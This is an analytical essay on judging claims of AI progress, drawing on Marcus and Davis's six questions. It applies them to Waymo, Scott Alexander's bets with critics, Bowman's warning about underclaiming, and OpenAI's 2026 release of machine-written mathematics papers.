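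Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its cars could already handle, but describes snowier weather as a work in progress. Denver gets plenty of snow, so this winter there should show how far that work has come.

A list of cities also doesn't show how well the cars handle detours. A reader would want to know how often the cars meet road closures that are not on their maps, and how often they get stuck or need help from a person.

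Marcus and Davis also asked whether a system could manage new conditions "without massive amounts of retraining", which is a different test. Waymo says it validates its system for particular kinds of weather, so the system's success in fog may owe a lot to work on fog. Passengers needn't care about this as long as the car drives safely, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the system would cope with a condition nobody had prepared it for.

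### When nobody outside can try it

Companies often announce results from models that the public can't use, or can use only with safeguards on. Tests by an outside evaluator with special access can then stand in for a demo. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. For the report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute ran the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. It also disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, which readers need to know to answer question 6. The result is strong evidence about what the models can do against an undefended network,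 but weaker evidence about one with a security team watching.

Evaluators depend on companies for access to AI systems, as Marcus and Davis found in 2020, but anyone can check some of the systems' outputs without that access. By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about maps built from polynomials. According to the conjecture, if a certain quantity calculated from such a map is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. To check a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate that quantity and find two points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find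 it.

Mathematicians can also check the papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 without access to the unreleased model behind them, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what produced it. But a correct proof shows only that the system succeeded once, perhaps with help. To know how many attempts failed, readers still need the full record of what the company tried.

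## Judging progress toward general AI without doubting too much

Question 5 is how far a success goes toward genuine AI. Readers can't settle this from the paper or a demo. It is the only one of the six questions that requires a theory of intelligence, because readers can't say that a task brings general AI closer without some view of what general intelligence consists of, and experts disagree about that.

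Marcus acknowledged that a system can be useful without being close to general intelligence. After his essay in The Gradient came out, he discussed GPT-2 with Brynjolfsson, the economist who had praised its interview. Neither thought GPT-2 was close to general intelligence, but Brynjolfsson argued that it could still have economic and social effects, for instance by writing posts for troll farms, and Marcus fully agreed.

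### Closed and open-ended tasks

Marcus and Davis base their own answer to question 5 on their distinction between closed and open-ended tasks. In a closed task such as a board game, a program can play itself millions of times and practice nearly every situation it will face. Conversation is open-ended, because nobody can write a simulator that produces everything people might say and mean.

In The Gradient, Marcus used this distinction against the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had written in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon. Marcus replied that this had held for board games but not, so far, for understanding conversation. He thought the nature of the problem and the available data mattered more than how long a person needs. He also accused DeepMind of arguing by "invited inference",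 that is, presenting games as grand challenges and leaving readers to assume that the same techniques would solve others.

The distinction was sound but limited. AlphaGo's way of learning did not produce a program that could talk, but language models learned to do so from the enormous amount of text people had already written, so their developers didn't need to simulate conversation. Marcus and Davis knew about this source of data but expected it to stop being useful much sooner than it did.

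### Alexander's argument and Marcus's answer

Scott Alexander thinks critics keep making the same mistake. In *My Bet*, he describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive system and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A larger model then does those tasks, and critics move on to slightly harder ones.

Alexander tested this on failures that Marcus had published in January 2020. He ran nine of the failed GPT-2 prompts on the 2022 version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly he graded. For example, GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", while GPT-3 answered "Greek". He also tried a similar prompt each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data. Rerunning only failures exaggerates improvement, as it did with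 his six GPT-3 prompts, but Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

Alexander then asked, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, why the improvement should stop below human level. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. The human brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate he calls irresponsible. If a network 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasons badly and one 1,000 times smaller reasons somewhat better, that isn't good evidence that a brain-sized network would fail. This is a strong reply to Marcus's conclusion in 2020 that GPT-2's failures were a clear sign to consider other approaches. It doesn't show that larger networks would succeed, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on whether the ability to model the world would emerge from making networks larger.

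Marcus answered that newer systems did better on the examples but still had the same general weakness. They were more likely to get any given prompt right because they had seen more text, but he saw no reason to think they had a model of how objects, people and causes behave. He offered to bet that with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed. The bet would have settled little, since both Marcus and Alexander thought the next model would be better and still flawed.

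Alexander bet one of his readers, Vitor, $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, with ten tries at each. According to his *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the best models managed none in June 2022, two in January 2024 and all five in mid-2025. He had claimed victory after only three months, but outside evaluators accepted only one scene, and he needed three.

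Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the model had mastered how parts combine into a whole. He pointed out that developers can train on prompts that have circulated for years. Within minutes he found a new scene that the same model got wrong four times in a row. Its five characters included a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. Alexander had also reported that the model failed on a more complicated prompt. So the two accounts are compatible. Making a model fail took a much stranger scene in 2025 than in 2022, but a determined person could still do it.

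### What would count against each view

"I can still break it" is true of any imperfect system, and of people too. Marcus's view is testable only if he says how hard it should become to break a system. He has offered several thresholds. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed if it had gone a week without users finding large numbers of ridiculous errors. In late 2024, Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet at 10:1 odds on whether AI would manage ten tasks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, noted that the tasks include producing a Pulitzer-caliber book and a Nobel-caliber discovery by the end of 2027.

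Question 4 applies to these thresholds too. Hardly any human could write a Pulitzer-caliber book, and few would look sensible after a week of questions from millions of strangers. A system could be as flexible as an ordinary adult and still fail both tests. Marcus's prediction about images is easier to score. In 2025 he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen errors that a teenager would notice. He predicted that such errors would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, so he will have been wrong if finding them takes him a week by then.

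In 2022, Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He gave the same chance that general AI, when it came, would develop from deep learning without people deliberately adding the kind of symbolic system that Marcus favors. The first forecast will have failed if ordinary adults can still easily find new prompts that the best models get wrong in 2029, and the second will have failed if general AI turns out to need hand-built logic.

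OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it can be to score the second forecast. ARC Prize reported that, on its ARC-AGI-3 test, the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar environments and recorded them in a compact symbolic notation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily" vindicating after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic world models. But if Astra learned to do this in training, Alexander could also say the result supports him, since his forecast ruled out only symbolic systems that people deliberately add. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the model to decide between Marcus and Alexander.

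### The 2019 verdicts in 2026

In 2019, Marcus wrote in The Gradient that AI could handle only limited conversations, and that machines able to converse naturally without human help were a long way off. That was a fair description at the time, but OpenAI released ChatGPT about three years later. Today's systems can converse "on seemingly any topic", according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, so Marcus's assessment is no longer correct.

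His other verdict was that general AI might be a couple of decades away, or around 2039. That verdict is still open. In September, Marcus called Astra impressive but not proof of general AI, and said the key question was how robust its new ability was. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet.

A harder case for him came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that the community around Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, has verified it.

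In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it did not mean general AI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and nothing like that exists for medicine or business. Marcus compared the moment to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with a method that turned out to be of little use elsewhere.

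The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could not even play checkers, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. The point about checking is much better. It updates the old distinction between closed and open tasks, since a computer can check whether a model's proof is right but not whether its business plan is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes nearly the same distinction as Marcus but reaches the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of what matters can be tested. If AI research can be tested, success in mathematics may lead fairly directly to general AI, even if the same methods don't help much with contracts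 or patients.

Davis's present view is harder to establish, since his list of *Surveys and commentary* has nothing from 2026. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that no existing system could reliably solve problems that combine elementary mathematics with common sense. The American Mathematical Society published the article in April 2024, but an earlier version dates from January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. Anyone quoting the claim today should first try some of the problems on a current model.

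### Underclaiming

Skipping that check leads to underclaiming. Samuel Bowman, then a colleague of Marcus and Davis at New York University, uses this term in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) for research claims that make the best systems look much less capable than they are.

His clearest case is about SQuAD, the reading benchmark behind Microsoft's claim. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could fool the leading systems, but not people, by adding text to the passages. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit.

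| System | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score on the altered version shrank from 61 points to 31. XLNet still lost 20 points when the text changed, but that was less than half the earlier drop. Even so, an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

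Delay makes this easy to do. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analyzing language models at a 2021 conference, and none covered a model newer than summer 2019. Five studied only BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while a newer model called DeBERTa got 96%. Davis had helped run an earlier competition of this kind, the Winograd Schema Challenge, and he and Marcus later coauthored the paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

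Bowman also warns about tests made up only of questions that a particular system got wrong. That system will score zero on them however good it is, and similar systems will do badly too. Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 test had a milder form of this problem, because they had dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well.

Underclaiming can do practical harm. Suppose a company uses a program to screen job applications and finds that it works well. If researchers say the program understands nothing, the company has little reason to believe them and may then ignore their accurate warning that the program is biased. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for what later systems will do. Bowman doesn't excuse hype, which he thinks is worst in company publicity and the media. His evidence consists mostly of case studies, so it can't show whether underclaiming is more or less common than overclaiming.

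Marcus and Davis's six questions don't guard against doubting too much. Each one prompts the reader to look for reasons to discount a success, and none prompts the same scrutiny of a reported failure. But a reader can easily adapt them to failures by asking what exactly the system failed at, how many wordings the critic tried, whether most people would have passed, and whether the newest model still fails.

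Doubt can go too far in forecasts as well. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls that readers told him in 2022 he was too optimistic about image generators, and that following complicated instructions would require an entirely new kind of AI. Vitor thought truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI. ChatGPT drew all five of the bet's scenes on the first try in 2025. But Alexander was wrong about the timing, because he had expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research.

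The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer case. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) reports that days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when it would be settled was 2035, and that a month earlier Terence Tao had suggested 2050. In 2024, Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it.

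Experts have also expected too much. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. By late 2019, according to Marcus, AI had not replaced any radiologists. None of these mistaken predictions justifies assuming that the next claim is either true or false.

### The six questions and OpenAI's mathematics release

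On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. This is a good test of the six questions because the achievement was real and the announcement left a lot out.

1. **What did the system do?** It wrote papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Häggström, himself a mathematician, described the release as 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known and important open problem, which is more than OpenAI reported. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, adds that OpenAI did not explain whether the model wrote each proof in one go or kept revising it with help from Lean.
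2. **How general is the result?** It covers many areas, including geometry, algebra and computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published something on roughly 9% of them. The papers reveal nothing about the model's abilities outside mathematics.
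3. **Is there a demo?** No. Outsiders can check the proofs but can't give the model problems of their own.
4. **Which humans did it beat?** OpenAI had no human baseline. Solving a problem that experts have attacked for decades means doing better than all of them, but some open problems have had little attention. A reader has to look at them one at a time.
5. **How far does it go toward genuine AI?** Marcus wrote that it could be a real step, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers.
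6. **How robust is it?** About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That is around 325 papers whose correctness readers need not worry about. The other 400 or so depend on human checking. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, as described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three in 722 is a tiny share, but a day is also very little time to read 400 papers.

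Questions 1, 2 and 6 are the most useful here because they help readers separate solutions from partial progress and checked proofs from unchecked ones. Question 5 has no firm answer. A reader who stopped at question 3 would dismiss hundreds of correct theorems because the model was private.

### What the list leaves out

None of the six questions asks how many attempts lie behind a success. The omission was already a problem in 2019, when a journalist chose each of GPT-2's published answers in *The Economist* from five candidates. Suppose a program gives a sensible answer one time in three. The chance that at least one of five answers is sensible is

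1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

so a program that usually talks nonsense can appear to make sense 87% of the time. Greg Brockman of OpenAI did something similar with judges that autumn. He tweeted one judge's fairly kind comment on an essay by GPT-2, but left out the harsher ones, including a complaint that the essay did not answer the question.

Marcus complained on October 7 that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate for the mathematics release. The figure of 4,000 problems answers much of that complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly got one prompt per problem, although one prompt can still start many attempts inside the system.

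None of the six questions covers whether the answers were in the training data, either. Answers to open problems are less likely to be there than answers to old exam questions. But a problem can stay on a list of open ones after someone has solved it in an obscure paper, so a careful reader would want to know who searched the literature for earlier solutions.

Who ran the test also matters. OpenAI ran the model itself and decided what to publish. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, who spoke of "the beginning, not the completion". Such advice is useful, but it does not replace having an outside group choose the problems and record every result.

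OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If that figure leaves out the failures, and each failure used as much computing power as a success, each problem with a result took about 4,000 / 372 × 3, or 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which is still little compared with months of a mathematician's time.

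Finally, a reader should ask for the model's date. This matters most for failures, as the SQuAD scores show, but old successes also mislead if the company has since changed the model behind the same product name. At the end of 2025, Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) described a fashion for predicting that general AI would take longer to arrive. Less than a year later, an AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
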